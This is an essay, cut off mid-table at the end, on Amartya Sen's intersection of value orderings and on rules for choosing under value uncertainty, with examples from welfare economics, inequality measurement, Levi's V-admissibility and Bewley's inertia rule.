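# Acting only when all admissible values agree: Sen's intersection of orderings as a rule for choice under value uncertainty

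## The ranking that all admissible values share

The intersection of orderings is a device from welfare economics for getting one ranking out of several that conflict. It ranks one option as at least as good as another only if all of the original rankings do. Amartya Sen developed it from 1970 onwards, first to compare gains and losses between people and then to compare inequality between societies. It also suits an agent who does not know which values are right. The agent can keep every standard of value that might be correct and look for the comparisons on which they all agree. Whether the agent should then act only on those comparisons depends a good deal on exactly how one states the rule.

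A retired man has £30,000 to give to his two grown daughters. Anna earns very little. Beth earns well, but she gave up two years of work to nurse him through an illness. He knows all this, and he knows what each of them would do with the money. He doesn't know whether he should divide it according to need, which favours Anna, according to desert, which favours Beth, or equally. No further fact about the daughters would settle this. He faces value uncertainty, which means he doesn't know which ranking of the options as better or worse is correct. If he didn't know whether Anna's landlord was about to raise her rent, that would be factual uncertainty. When the competing standards are moral theories, philosophers call value uncertainty "moral uncertainty".

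The father can still rank some options, though. Suppose he could also leave the money in an account where fees will use it all up. An equal split is better than that by the standard of need, because Anna gets something, and by the standard of desert, because Beth does. Equality in its barest form requires only that the daughters receive the same amount, so it ranks the two options equally. The split is therefore better by two standards and worse by none, and the father can prefer it without deciding which standard is right. This method does not rank the split against giving everything to Anna.

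### The definitions

Bossert (1999), in *Intersection Quasi-Orderings*, defines an ordering as a relation that is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself), transitive (if x is at least as good as y, and y at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z), and complete (any two different options are either ranked one above the other or tied). A quasi-ordering is reflexive and transitive but need not be complete. If it leaves some pairs unranked, it is an incomplete ranking.

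A value ordering ranks the options from better to worse by one standard of value. An admissible ordering is a value ordering that the agent has not ruled out as a guide to choice; how an agent should go about ruling orderings out is a hard problem in its own right, and for the moment the set is simply given. The intersection ordering then has a one-line definition:

x is at least as good as y in the intersection exactly when x is at least as good as y on every admissible ordering.

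In the intersection, x is strictly better than y when x is at least as good as y on every admissible ordering and strictly better on at least one. This is a weaker requirement than being strictly better on all of them. In the father's case, for example, the equal split is better than the waste even though the two are level on equality. Bossert's general recipe, which places x strictly above y when x is at least as good as y and the reverse does not hold, yields the same definition. The two agree because each admissible ordering is complete, so if y is not at least as good as x on some ordering, x must be strictly better on that ordering.

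Two options are unranked when neither is at least as good as the other in the intersection. This happens exactly when some admissible ordering puts the first strictly above the second and another does the reverse. Being unranked is different from being equally good. If two options are equally good on every ordering, a small improvement to one makes it better than the other, whereas a small improvement to one of two unranked options usually leaves them unranked. For example, if £10 were added to the pot in the equal split, splitting the money and giving it all to Anna would still be unranked for the father.

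The intersection is always reflexive and transitive, because each of the orderings is, but it may not be complete. Adding more admissible orderings can't make it complete. A pair is unranked when two admissible orderings rank it in opposite ways, and those two still disagree however many others are added. A new ordering can break a tie between two options that every earlier ordering ranked equally. For any other ranked pair, it either changes nothing or makes the pair unranked. An agent who is modest about values, and so admits more of them, may therefore be able to compare fewer options.

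### Five options and three orderings

In this example, an agent can either do nothing (N) or take one of four actions (A, B, C or D). The scores below generate the three admissible value orderings.

| Option | v1 | v2 | v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| N (do nothing) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| C | 5 | 1 | −1 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only the order within each column affects the intersection. Multiplying every score under v2 by a thousand would not change it, so the agent does not need to know whether a point of v1 is worth more or less than a point of v2. Doing nothing is also an option and is ranked with the others in each ordering.

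Five options make ten pairs, four of which are ranked. A, B and D each score above 0 in every column, so each is better than N, leaving things alone. A is also better than C, scoring 6 against 5 on v1, 2 against 1 on v2, and 2 against −1 on v3. The remaining six pairs are unranked. From best to worst, the order of the other four options is A, C, D, B on v1 and B, D, A, C on both v2 and v3, so every pair among them except A and C is reversed. The sixth unranked pair is C and N, because C is better than N on v1 and v2 but slightly worse on v3.

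The shared ranking covers fewer pairs as each ordering is added. With v2 alone, all ten pairs are ranked. Adding v3, which closely resembles v2, leaves every pair ranked except C and N. Adding v1 as well leaves only four ranked pairs. The number of orderings matters less here than how much they differ, a point this report returns to below with real data.

### Nero and the Romans

Sen developed the intersection to solve a problem in welfare economics, not to guide uncertain agents. The utilitarian economists of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries judged policies by adding up everyone's utility, which presupposes that units of welfare can be compared between people. In the 1930s Lionel Robbins and others persuaded much of the profession that such comparisons had no scientific basis. That left the Pareto criterion, by which a change is an improvement if at least one person gains and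 nobody loses. Almost every real policy makes someone worse off, so economists could rarely use the criterion to judge one.

Sen (1970) observed in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability* that all the attention had gone to two positions, that welfare is fully comparable between people or that it is not comparable at all. Yet people constantly make judgments that fit neither. Sen gave a well-known example in his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*. Hardly anyone has difficulty accepting that Nero's gain from the burning of Rome was smaller than the combined losses of all the other Romans. People can accept this without committing to an exact rate of exchange between Nero's gain and another Roman's loss.

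The method weights each person's utility and adds up the results, but the weights are known only within limits. Each permitted assignment of weights gives one complete ordering of the outcomes, and the shared ranking consists of the judgments common to all these orderings. Suppose Nero gains 10 units from the fire, each of 1,000 Romans loses 5, and each person's weight may lie anywhere between 0.1 and 10. The weighted change in welfare is then 10 times Nero's weight minus 5 times the sum of the Romans' weights.

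| Weights | With 1,000 Romans | With 100 Romans |
|---|---|---|
| Nero 10, each Roman 0.1 | −400 | +50 |
| Everyone 1 | −4,990 | −490 |
| Nero 0.1, each Roman 10 | −49,999 | −4,999 |

The top row gives Nero's welfare the most weight of any permitted weighting, counting one unit of it as worth a hundred of anyone else's. With 1,000 victims, the fire does more harm than good even on this weighting, so it does more harm than good on all the others too. The intersection therefore ranks burning Rome below sparing it, and this result doesn't require choosing a single weight. With only 100 victims, the top row turns positive while the others stay negative. Because the weightings disagree, the intersection leaves burning Rome and sparing it unranked.

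Limiting the weights can restore the verdict that the fire is worse. Suppose they run from 1/k to k. On the weighting most favourable to Nero, his gain is 10k and the loss from n Romans is 5n/k, so the fire is worse on every weighting once n exceeds 2k². With 100 Romans, k must be below about 7.07, so weights between a seventh and seven would be narrow enough. At k = 1, everyone's units count the same and the ranking is the complete utilitarian one. If k has no upper limit, no number of Romans is enough, and the two outcomes are unranked, as they are under the Pareto criterion. Sen wanted to open up the continuum of assumptions between these extremes. Blackorby (1975), in *Degrees of Cardinality and Aggregate Partial Orderings*, developed a different procedure that also gives a nested sequence of shared rankings, and characterised the minimal amount of interpersonal comparison that an aggregate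 ordering requires for any two social states.

Sen sets out the mathematics in *Aggregation Quasi-Orderings*, a chapter of *Collective Choice and Social Welfare* (1970). In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) describes the resulting ranking as less complete than the utilitarian ranking and more complete than the Pareto ranking. Pivato also argues that crude comparisons are enough for many public decisions, such as moving wealth from the fabulously rich to the destitute, paying for disaster relief, or quarantining a few people to stop a plague that would kill millions. These are fair examples, but in each of them, as with Nero's fire, the stakes are so lopsided that the ranking stays the same across a wide range of weights. That would not be true of a tax reform that makes half the population slightly better off and the other half slightly worse off, so partial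 comparability is rather poor at settling matters such as budgets.

### Inequality, and agreement among infinitely many measures

By 1973 Sen had extended the study of incomplete rankings to inequality, where the competing orderings come from different measures rather than different weights. Economists have many formulas for reducing an income distribution to one number, and these formulas can rank the same distributions differently. A World Bank handbook, *A Unified Approach to Measuring Poverty and Inequality*, compares two societies of six people. Incomes, in thousands of dollars, are 4, 5, 6, 7, 14 and 16 in the first and 3.4, 6, 6.1, 6.5, 14 and 16 in the second. Both total 52. The Gini coefficient, which is based on the gaps between every pair of incomes, ranks the first society as slightly more unequal. An Atkinson measure, which compares the geometric mean of the incomes with the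 ordinary mean and so reacts strongly to very low incomes, ranks the second as more unequal.

| | First society | Second society |
|---|---|---|
| Gini coefficient | 0.282 | 0.280 |
| Atkinson measure | 0.127 | 0.132 |
| Share of the poorest sixth | 7.7% | 6.5% |
| Share of the poorest third | 17.3% | 18.1% |
| Share of the poorest half | 28.8% | 29.8% |

The last three rows show why the measures rank the two societies differently. They are points on the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of total income held by the poorest x percent of the population against x. The poorest person has a larger share in the first society, but the poorest two or three together have a larger share in the second, so the curves cross. A measure that puts most weight on the lowest incomes will rank the first society as more equal, while one that puts more weight on the middle will rank the second as more equal.

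When two different Lorenz curves do not cross, one distribution Lorenz-dominates the other, meaning that the poorest p percent hold at least as large a share of total income in it for every p, and a larger share for some p. The handbook names four properties that guarantee that any two inequality measures that have them will agree in this case. Measured inequality must not change when people swap incomes, when the whole population is copied, or when all incomes are multiplied by the same factor, and it must not rise when a richer person transfers income to a poorer one.

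Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990), in *Inequality and Welfare in Market Economies*, describe the general method as a "unanimity" partial ordering, which contains only the rankings that every admissible welfare function shares. They recount the theorem that made it famous, which Anthony Atkinson proved in 1970. The theorem covers every way of judging distributions of a fixed total income by adding up some function of each person's income, where the function is the same for everyone, rises with income, and rises more slowly the richer the person is. These infinitely many functions all agree that one distribution is better than another exactly when its Lorenz curve dominates the other's. An analyst can therefore check infinitely many value orderings by drawing two curves, which is a large part of why the approach survived. Jenkins (2020), in *Inequality comparisons with ordinal data*, adapted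 it to answers about life satisfaction in six countries and still found a substantial number of unanimous rankings. Beach and Davidson (2025) supply statistical tests for dominance criteria of this family.

An agent with a handful of moral theories cannot draw a curve and would have to check the theories one at a time. Shorrocks and Slottje (2002), in *Approximating unanimity orderings*, tested whether a short list gives the same result as a long one for inequality measures, using income data from 80 countries. Three or four measures were enough to predict Lorenz dominance with 99 per cent accuracy, provided that two of them concentrated on the extreme ends of the distribution, the very poor and the very rich. The families of measures that economists normally use did much worse. Someone who relies on them may miss most of the cases in which the curves cross, and so find agreement where the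 full class of measures is divided.

That finding should worry anyone who plans to act on agreement among values. Leaving out an ordering can only add agreement, so a short list of similar views will make the values look more unanimous than they are. Shorrocks and Slottje suggest that similar lessons will hold for other unanimity orderings. In the five-option example, an agent who had considered v2 and v3 but overlooked v1 would have been confident that B was the best option.

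Foster and colleagues found another way in which agreement can mislead. In their example of a three-person market economy, the rich person gives a little of each good to the two poorer ones. The income shares of both poor people rise, so the new distribution of income Lorenz-dominates the old. But the gift also shifts demand, which raises the price of the one good that the poor buy and leaves one of them worse off. Utilities move from 600, 600 and 610 to about 593, 601 and 608. Every welfare function in the broad class that Foster and colleagues consider counts that as a loss, even though the orderings based on income shares all favor the gift. The logic of the intersection is sound here, but income shares were the wrong description of the options, and agreement among orderings can't correct that.

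### Where several orderings come from

Uncertainty is only one reason to work with several orderings. The father with two daughters supposes there is a correct answer that he has not found. Another person might have thought carefully and concluded that the considerations do not determine a single ranking. Or the orderings may belong to different people, each of whom is quite sure of their own.

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, illustrates the unresolved conflict of values with a man named Ashraf, who can prevent one of two terrorist attacks but not both. One would destroy the ancient city of Nineveh without killing anyone, and the other would kill a thousand people elsewhere. Ashraf may reason as well as anyone can and still conclude that neither outcome is at least as good as the other. He can still rank many other pairs; for example, he would rather lose Nineveh than the whole of Syria.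 The example will fail for readers who feel that a thousand lives plainly outweigh a city, but the structure it illustrates does not depend on that pair.

Sen illustrates disagreement among people with the campaign against slavery. Adam Smith and Mary Wollstonecraft would have described the ideal society differently, with Smith probably leaving more room for markets, but both could firmly rank a world without slavery above a world with it. Miyagishima and Yoshida (2026), in *Separable social welfare evaluation without completeness*, formalize this idea. They start from a few conditions on an incomplete social ranking, including that any gain in a person's welfare counts as an improvement and that a transfer from the better off to the worse off never counts as a loss. From these they derive a set of functions for evaluating society, which they interpret as representing people's different views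 on how much weight equality deserves. They have in mind global environmental policy and pandemics, where such differences persist.

We cannot tell from the shared ranking alone which of these situations produced it. Bossert's paper proves a theorem, first established by David Donaldson and John Weymark in 1998, that every quasi-ordering is the intersection of some collection of orderings. The proof first groups tied options together, which leaves a strict ranking with gaps. Ben Dushnik and E. W. Miller showed in 1941 that any such ranking is the intersection of a collection of complete strict rankings. Replacing each group with its tied options then gives the orderings. So any reflexive and transitive ranking with gaps, including Ashraf's, has the same form as the ranking of an agent who is torn between complete orderings, even if Ashraf never had any such orderings in mind.

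The shared ranking also does not determine which orderings produced it. The four verdicts in the five-option example also result from just two orderings, one running A, C, B, D, N from best to worst and the other D, B, A, N, C. D comes first on the second of these but on none of v1, v2 and v3. An agent who keeps only the intersection therefore can't tell whether D comes first on any admissible ordering, and some rules for choice use that information.

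What an unranked pair means depends on where the different admissible values come from. For the uncertain father, there may be a true answer he doesn't know about whether the split is better than giving everything to Anna. For Ashraf, it is false that saving Nineveh is at least as good as saving the thousand, and the converse is also false. Sen stresses that both statements have definite truth values. In the social case, each citizen may have an answer, but the citizens don't all share one.

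Sen also distinguishes tentative from assertive incompleteness. Incompleteness is tentative when more information or more thought could still close the gap, and assertive when the gap is the conclusion and nobody expects it to close. Value uncertainty is not always tentative. Sen groups gaps in information that nobody can bridge in practice with judgments that reasoning cannot resolve, and a question of value might have a right answer that no one who has to act will ever be in a position to know. Conflict of values can also be tentative, since a conflict that looks final can later give way to a better argument.

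The distinction matters when an agent can postpone a decision, because waiting may resolve a tentative gap in the ranking but not an assertive one. Even a tentative gap may remain when the agent has to decide, and at that point, Sen remarks, advice to gather more information or reflect further only evades the question.

A ranking does not by itself determine what to choose. With a complete ordering of a few options, it is easy to miss that taking the top option is a further step. The shared ranking of N, A, B, C and D has no top option. A, B and D are all better than doing nothing, but none of them is at least as good as both of the others. Sen's view is that the agent may take any of the three, since no alternative is better in the shared ranking. One could instead infer that the agent has no justification for taking any of them, since for each, some admissible ordering ranks another option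 higher. The definition of the intersection is compatible with both views.

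## Four rules for choosing from a shared ranking

Given a menu, the set of options open to an agent, a rule for choice specifies which ones the agent may take. The most familiar rule is to take any optimal option, meaning one that is at least as good as every option on the menu. In the shared ranking, this means that every admissible ordering must put it first, alone or in a tie. None of the options in the five-option example qualifies, so this rule leaves the agent with no permitted choice there, not even doing nothing.

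A weaker rule permits choosing any maximal option, meaning one that no other option on the menu is better than. Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, built a general account of rational choice on maximal options, partly because agents may have to choose even if they haven't finished judging. In the example, A, B and D are maximal. C is not, because A is better than it, and neither is N.

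### How optimal and maximal options are related

Write x R y for "x is at least as good as y", and x P y for "x is better than y", which means that x R y holds and y R x does not. For a menu S, the two sets are:

- Optimal: B(S) = {x in S : x R y for every y in S}
- Maximal: M(S) = {x in S : there is no y in S with y P x}

Sen proved three theorems about these sets, numbered 5.1 to 5.3, and all of them have short proofs.

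By Theorem 5.1, every optimal option is maximal (B(S) ⊆ M(S)), but not every maximal option is optimal. If x is optimal, then x R y holds for every y on the menu. An option y is better than x only if x R y fails, so no option on the menu is better than x. The converse fails when x and y are the only options and neither is at least as good as the other, because both are then maximal and neither is optimal.

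By Theorem 5.2, when the set of options is finite, every non-empty menu S has a maximal option (that is, M(S) is non-empty) if and only if R is acyclic. A ranking is acyclic when no chain of improvements leads back to its start. In symbols, if x₁ P x₂, x₂ P x₃, …, xₙ₋₁ P xₙ, then xₙ P x₁ does not hold. Acyclicity is sufficient because we can start with any option on the menu and keep moving to a better one while one exists. This process never returns to an earlier option, and the menu is finite, so it must end at a maximal option. Acyclicity is also necessary. If the ranking has a cycle, such as a better than b, b better than c, and c better than a, then the menu containing only the options in that cycle has no maximal option, because each is worse than another.

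The intersection is transitive, so it never produces such a cycle, and an agent using it always has at least one maximal option on a finite menu. An infinite menu may have none. If the agent could choose any whole number of pounds and more were always better, every option would be worse than some other, so none would be maximal even though the ranking is complete.

By Theorem 5.3, the optimal set B(S) equals the maximal set M(S) if R is complete, or if R is transitive and B(S) is non-empty. Suppose R is complete and x is maximal. If x R y failed for some y on the menu, completeness would give y R x, so y would be better than x, contradicting the maximality of x. Now suppose R is transitive, b is optimal and x is maximal. Then b R x, and since b is not better than x, x R b. Because b R y for every y on the menu, transitivity gives x R y, so x is optimal.

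The second condition matters more for an agent with several admissible orderings. Because the intersection is always transitive, its optimal and maximal options are the same whenever it has any optimal ones. On any finite menu, requiring an optimal option therefore permits either all the maximal options or no options at all.

*Optimization and Beyond* (2024), a paper on what to do when no best option exists, separates cases where the ranking has a cycle from cases where it has gaps. The intersection can have gaps but not cycles, so if a finite menu has no optimal option, some pair of options on it is unranked.

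### Buridan's ass

In the old story, a donkey stands between two haystacks, cannot decide which to go for, and dies of hunger. Sen prefers to think that one stack was probably larger or more luscious and the donkey couldn't work out which. Either stack was clearly better than starving, so both were maximal, but the donkey could not identify either as optimal. On this reading, it "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'". People often suppose instead that the donkey was indifferent between the stacks. Sen objects that this makes the donkey much more foolish than it needs to be, since an indifferent donkey could lose nothing by going for either one.

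Levi (2004), in *The Second Worst in Practical Conflict*, uses the story in the usual way, as a tie between two optimal options. The rule of choosing an optimal option then lets the donkey eat from either stack, although the donkey may still want guidance in picking one. The story is therefore an objection to that rule only on Sen's reading.

A decision theorist could object that a donkey with no idea which stack is larger should expect the same amount of hay from each, which turns Sen's version back into a tie. I think that objection is fair for hay but weaker for Ashraf, who must choose between saving Nineveh and saving a thousand lives, because his difficulty isn't an unknown quantity that he could estimate.

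Sen's *Reason and Justice* uses Ashraf's case to make its main argument, that reasoning about a choice can be complete without finding a best option. A critic who thinks Ashraf is mistaken to leave the two outcomes unranked must also assume that if x is not better than y, then y is at least as good as x. Sen asks what could justify that assumption. It would make decisions easier, but citing that as a reason begs the question, because Ashraf can already decide. If his options also include several worse outcomes, such as the destruction of all of Iraq, he has good reason to avoid those and accept either of the two maximal ones. Reasoning alone does not determine which of the two he should take, and Sen sees nothing to regret in that.

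For Sen, a pair is unranked when the agent's best reasoning cannot put either option above the other. Ashraf should still try to rank every pair and will often succeed, so the argument does not excuse laziness. The lack of a common unit is not what leaves a pair unranked, since someone who loves bananas and hates apples will take the banana without worrying about how to measure both fruits on one scale.

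Requiring a best option can also stall a theory of justice. John Rawls imagined people choosing principles for their society without knowing their own place in it, and the later stages of his theory start from the principles they all agree on. Sen points out that these stages cannot begin if the people agree only on a partial ranking. Yet a partial ranking may be enough to show that a society should end a famine.

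This argument applies only partly to the father dividing money between his daughters. He thinks there is a correct standard that he hasn't found, so his reasoning isn't finished in the way Ashraf's is. His reason for accepting a maximal option is instead that he has to do something with the money, and leaving it to the fees is also a choice.

### The inertia rule

Unlike the rules for optimal and maximal options, the inertia rule gives special status to what the agent was going to do anyway. It comes from the economist Truman Bewley, who was writing about uncertain facts rather than uncertain values. *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (Bewley 2002, first circulated in 1986) describes an agent who takes a whole set of probabilities seriously instead of settling on one. This agent prefers one gamble to another only if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. Sen's intersection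 has the same structure, with value orderings in place of probabilities.

Bewley then adds two assumptions about behaviour. Under the Maximality Assumption, the agent always follows a plan that no other plan dominates, where one plan dominates another if its expected value is higher under every probability in the set. Under the Inertia Assumption, when an unforeseen decision comes up, the agent changes plan only if the new plan dominates the old one.

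The version for values replaces the old plan with a default option d. If nothing on the menu is better than d in the intersection, the agent keeps d. If something is, the agent may move to any option that is both better than d and maximal:

- If y P d for some y in S, the permitted options are {x in M(S) : x P d}.
- Otherwise, the only permitted option is d.

On a finite menu, this rule always permits at least one option. If some option is better than d, the climb in the proof of Theorem 5.2 can start from d, and by transitivity it stops at an option better than d.

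In the five-option example, if the default is N, the agent may move to A, B or D. If the default is A, B or D, no option is better, so the agent must keep the default. If the default is C, the agent may move only to A, since B and D are unranked against C.

When N is the default, the inertia rule permits the same options as the rule of choosing a maximal one, but this is a coincidence of the example. Without A, nothing on the menu would be better than C, so C would be maximal. The inertia rule would still forbid moving from N to C, because C scores −1 on v3 and N scores 0. Under this rule, a single admissible ordering can block a departure from the default, however strongly the others favour it.

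In Bewley's theory, the default is whatever the agent already plans to do, which need not be inactivity. Once the agent accepts an alternative, that becomes the new default. The order in which options appear can therefore determine which one the agent ends up with. Suppose an agent starts with N and D appears first. The agent moves to D and stays there when A and B appear later. If A had appeared first, the agent would have ended up with A.

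Bewley's relation differs from the intersection in requiring a strict improvement under every probability, whereas the intersection allows ties on some orderings. Suppose the father's money is already in the account where fees will use it all up. An equal split only ties with that waste on bare equality, so the intersection lets him move the money to an equal split, but a rule requiring strict improvement on all three standards does not.

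The inertia rule is consistent with rationality but does not follow from it. Bewley calls it an extra assumption and grants that choosing a plan incomparable with the initial one would be equally rational. An agent therefore needs a further reason to adopt the rule, such as a wish to change plans less often.

### Options that are best on some way of valuing

Isaac Levi argued in *Hard Choices* (1986) that agents often have to choose before they have balanced their conflicting values. A rational act then need only be "admissible", not optimal. Sen credits Levi with seeing that such conflicts leave open the question of what to do, but the two answer it differently.

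Levi's answer is V-admissibility, which *Optimization and Beyond* defines as follows. The agent has two or more permissible valuations, each of which gives every option a number, and every weighted average of these is also permissible. An option is V-admissible if it is best on at least one permissible valuation, and the agent may choose any V-admissible option but no others. The table applies this rule and the others to the five options, with "yes" marking a permitted choice.

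| Option | v1 | v2 | v3 | Optimal | Maximal | Inertia, default N | Inertia, default A | V-admissible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 0 | 0 | 0 | no | no | no | no | no |
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 2 | 6 | 4 | no | yes | yes | no | yes |
| C | 5 | 1 | −1 | no | no | no | no | no |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | no | yes | yes | no | no |

D is the interesting case. It does not come first on v1, v2 or v3, so the only question is whether some mixture of them could put it first. Let the weights on the three be w₁, w₂ and w₃, none of them negative and all adding up to 1. The weighted scores are:

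- A: 6w₁ + 2w₂ + 2w₃ = 2 + 4w₁
- B: 2w₁ + 6w₂ + 4w₃ = 4 − 2w₁ + 2w₂
- D: 3

If w₁ is more than a quarter, A scores more than 3. If w₁ is a quarter or less, B scores at least 3.5. So on every mixture, at least one of A and B scores higher than D. D is still maximal, because neither A nor B scores higher than D on every mixture. A scores lower than D when w₁ is below a quarter, and B scores lower than D when w₁ is large enough.

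A lottery that gives a 40 per cent chance of A and a 60 per cent chance of B has expected scores of 3.6 on v1, 4.4 on v2 and 3.2 on v3, all above 3. If that lottery were on the menu and the agent judged lotteries by expected score, D would no longer be maximal either.

Levi's *Obligation and Permission When There Is a Second Best* (2006) argues against such options using the example of two leaders, George and Tony, who must act together in the Iraq War. George ranks staying the course first, a phased withdrawal second, and cutting and running last. Tony ranks them in reverse. They value the possible outcomes identically and disagree only about probabilities, but Levi applies the same test to conflicts of value. If each man's best option scores 1, his worst scores 0, and the phased withdrawal scores 0.4 for both, then the withdrawal's weighted average is 0.4 whatever weights the two men get,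 while at least one of the other options always averages 0.5 or more. Levi calls such an option "second worst", since both men place it nearer the bottom than the top. If it scored 0.6 for both, it would be the best option at equal weights and so a reasonable compromise.

Some algebra shows that the middle option is best on some mixture, and so admissible, exactly when its scores for the two men add up to at least 1. Levi instead treats it as inadmissible exactly when both scores are below one half. That test wrongly admits an option with scores of 0.4 and 0.55, which add up to only 0.95. The correction doesn't affect Levi's main point that a maximal option can be a poor compromise however the competing views are weighed.

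To Levi, permitting the second-worst option weakens the standards of rationality to the point of "intolerable abandonment." He and Sen disagree about whether an agent can judge an option by comparing it with each alternative separately. Under both rules, D is permissible when compared with A alone, because it does better on v2 and v3, and when compared with B alone, because it does better on v1. Sen's test uses only these pairwise comparisons, so D remains permissible when A and B are both available. Levi's test compares all the options at once and excludes D. Levi acknowledges that this breaks a condition many economists place on consistent choice, that an option permissible in each of several menus should also be permissible in the combined menu.

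An agent who fears getting values badly wrong might prefer D, because it scores 3 on every ordering, while A and B each score as low as 2 on at least one. But that reason requires comparing a 3 on one ordering with a 2 on another, and the intersection was meant to avoid such comparisons.

V-admissibility also requires more information than the intersection does. Suppose D scored 3.5 on every ordering instead of 3. The order within each column would stay the same, so the intersection and the set of maximal options would too. But a mixture with 35 per cent of the weight on v1 and 65 per cent on v3 would give 3.4 to A, 3.3 to B and 3.5 to D, making D V-admissible. V-admissibility therefore depends on the sizes of the gaps within each column. It still doesn't depend on the scale of one column relative to another, since multiplying all the v2 scores by a thousand changes the weights at which each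 option is best, but not the set of options that are best under some mixture.

An agent who can only say which options are better, and not by how much, cannot apply this part of Levi's rule. It is also unclear whether an agent who is uncertain about values should count mixtures at all. Levi argues that a weighted average preserves every comparison that the original views share, and that an open-minded agent should not rule it out without a reason. His argument depends on the claim that value and probability judgments are neither true nor false. When two people disagree about a fact, Levi says, suspending judgment means taking both answers seriously and need not introduce a third. Values and probabilities are different, on his view, because a mixture of value or probability judgments cannot be false.

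The father does think there is a truth. If he is sure that the one correct standard is need, desert or equality, he already believes that a half-and-half mixture of need and desert is wrong. Levi's reason for including mixtures therefore suits Ashraf's conflict better than the father's uncertainty. Leaving out the mixtures doesn't affect D in its original form, since it doesn't come first on v1, v2 or v3.

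V-admissibility is stricter than maximality in the table, but ties can reverse this. On the barest standard of equality, leaving the money in the account that fees will use up ties with the equal split, and no option is better than either. Leaving the money there is therefore V-admissible by the definition above, but it is not maximal, because the equal split is better in the intersection. Putting any weight on need or desert removes the anomaly.

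### Where the full-agreement rule belongs

Under the full-agreement rule, an agent may act only if every admissible ordering supports the act. The strict version permits only what is optimal in the intersection, and the default version is the inertia rule. Both use Sen's ranking, but neither is Sen's rule for choice. Sen would let the agent choose A over B even though v2 and v3 both favour B, because the shared ranking does not put B above A. Anyone who cites Sen's work as a reason to act only on unanimous support is combining his method for comparing options with a much more demanding rule for choice than his own.

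The strict version fails because it permits nothing on every finite menu where it differs from Sen's rule (Theorem 5.3). It therefore never gives the agent better guidance than Sen's rule does. It isn't cautious in these cases either, since it prohibits keeping the default along with everything else, so the donkey is forbidden to starve as well as to eat from either stack.

An agent can always follow the default version of the rule, and a donkey whose default is starving may eat from either stack. But this version favours the default over every option unranked against it. Two agents with the same values and menu may therefore have to choose differently, one keeping A and the other B, only because they started with different defaults. An agent who starts with D must keep it, although every mixture of the three valuations ranks A or B above D.

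## The case for acting only on full agreement

The strict version of full agreement isn't cautious, so anyone defending caution has to defend the inertia rule. Bewley introduced inertia to explain economic behaviour, including why people bet so little.

Bewley's theory can explain why people disagree about joint decisions every day but seldom bet outside casinos and racetracks. In standard decision theory, a person has a single probability for every event. If two people with the same aims, options and information choose differently, their probabilities must differ, so some bet should attract them both. In Bewley's theory, each person has a range of probabilities. Suppose Ruth puts the chance that a new shop will succeed between 30 and 60 per cent, and Paul puts it between 50 and 80. Consider a ticket that pays £1 if the shop succeeds. Paul will buy it only for less than 50p, and Ruth will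 sell it only for more than 60p, so they stay with the status quo of not betting even though they disagree.

The same gap between buying and selling prices could explain why many kinds of insurance don't exist. Bewley came to the theory out of "exasperation and defeat" after failing to explain rigid wages and layoffs by private information and risk aversion. He presented all this as speculation that needed careful empirical testing.

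He also described two forms of inertia besides the one for unforeseen options. In the first, the agent foresees that new options may appear, but takes them up only if doing so is better than ignoring them under every probability. The second is looser and is meant for people who cannot plan their whole lives in advance. In this form, the agent drops a plan only for something that looks like an improvement at the time.

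The looser form can leave a person worse off, as Bewley's example shows. A woman earns 5 in a good year and 3 in a bad one, and puts the chance of a bad year between a sixth and a third. She borrows 2 against next year's income. An insurer then unexpectedly offers her two units in a bad year for each unit she gives up in a good one. The offer is worth taking if the chance of a bad year is a third but not if it is a sixth, so under inertia she refuses. If she had allowed for such an offer from the start, a plan to borrow slightly more and insure if the offer came would have been better under every probability in her range. Bewley admits that, beyond the appeal of changing plans less often, there seems to be "little more that one can say" for inertia of this kind.

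In his theory, only beliefs are multiple, so the woman knows what she wants and is unsure only about the facts. Replacing probabilities with value orderings is mathematically easy, but it is an added step. A theory of missing insurance markets gives the father no reason to leave his money where it is, though four other arguments might.

### Agreement as a guarantee

1. The correct value ordering is among the admissible ones.
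2. If an option is better than the default in the intersection, the correct ordering does not rank it below the default.
3. An agent should leave the default only when sure that the correct ordering does not rank the move as a loss.
4. Therefore an agent should leave the default only for an option that is better in the intersection.

Premise 1 is false for Ashraf, who does not think there is one correct ordering. It may also be false for an agent who has overlooked an ordering. For example, leaving out v1 made B look like the best of the five options.

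Premise 2 follows from premise 1 and the definition of the intersection. Together, the two premises are a good reason to allow moves that every ordering supports. However, they guarantee only an improvement on the default. Going from N to A is a gain on every ordering, but if v2 is correct, the agent has taken 2 points when 6 were available.

The word "only" in the conclusion depends on premise 3, which requires certainty for leaving the default but not for staying with it. Suppose the default is A. Moving to B is worse than staying on v1 but better on v2 and v3, so the agent cannot be sure of avoiding a loss either way.

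### Choosing without weights

1. Agents often have no defensible credences in value orderings, and no common scale on which to compare a gain by one standard with a loss by another.
2. A rule for choice should not demand information that the agent lacks.
3. The inertia rule demands only the order of the options by each standard, and a default.
4. More permissive rules demand credences or a common scale.
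5. Therefore agents should use the inertia rule.

Premise 1 is plausible about scales, because the father has no idea how much desert outweighs a given amount of need. It is less plausible about credences, because he may be quite sure that need is the more likely standard even if he cannot put a number on his confidence in bare equality.

Premise 2 is reasonable, but it doesn't require agents to ignore information they have. Under the inertia rule, an ordering with one chance in a thousand of being correct can block a move as effectively as one that is almost certain. An agent could avoid this by excluding very improbable orderings, but that requires credences, so premise 3 is too generous.

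Premise 4 is false because Sen's rule of choosing any maximal option uses the same orderings and doesn't need a default. The argument is fair against weighting schemes, but it doesn't support choosing inertia over Sen's rule.

### Waiting until the values are clearer

1. The agent will know more later about which ordering is correct.
2. Keeping the default leaves the present options open until then.
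3. The loss from waiting is small compared with what better knowledge may gain.
4. Therefore the agent should keep the default while the alternatives are unranked against it.

Suppose the father's £30,000 is now in a safe account, he has set aside bare equality, and in a year he will know whether need or desert is the correct standard. The table scores each plan by its outcome if the standard heading the column is correct. In the first case, delay lowers the score by one point because a daughter goes without the money for a year. In the second case, he knows that Anna's landlord will evict her this winter unless she pays her arrears.

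| Plan | Need, cheap delay | Desert, cheap delay | Need, eviction | Desert, eviction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
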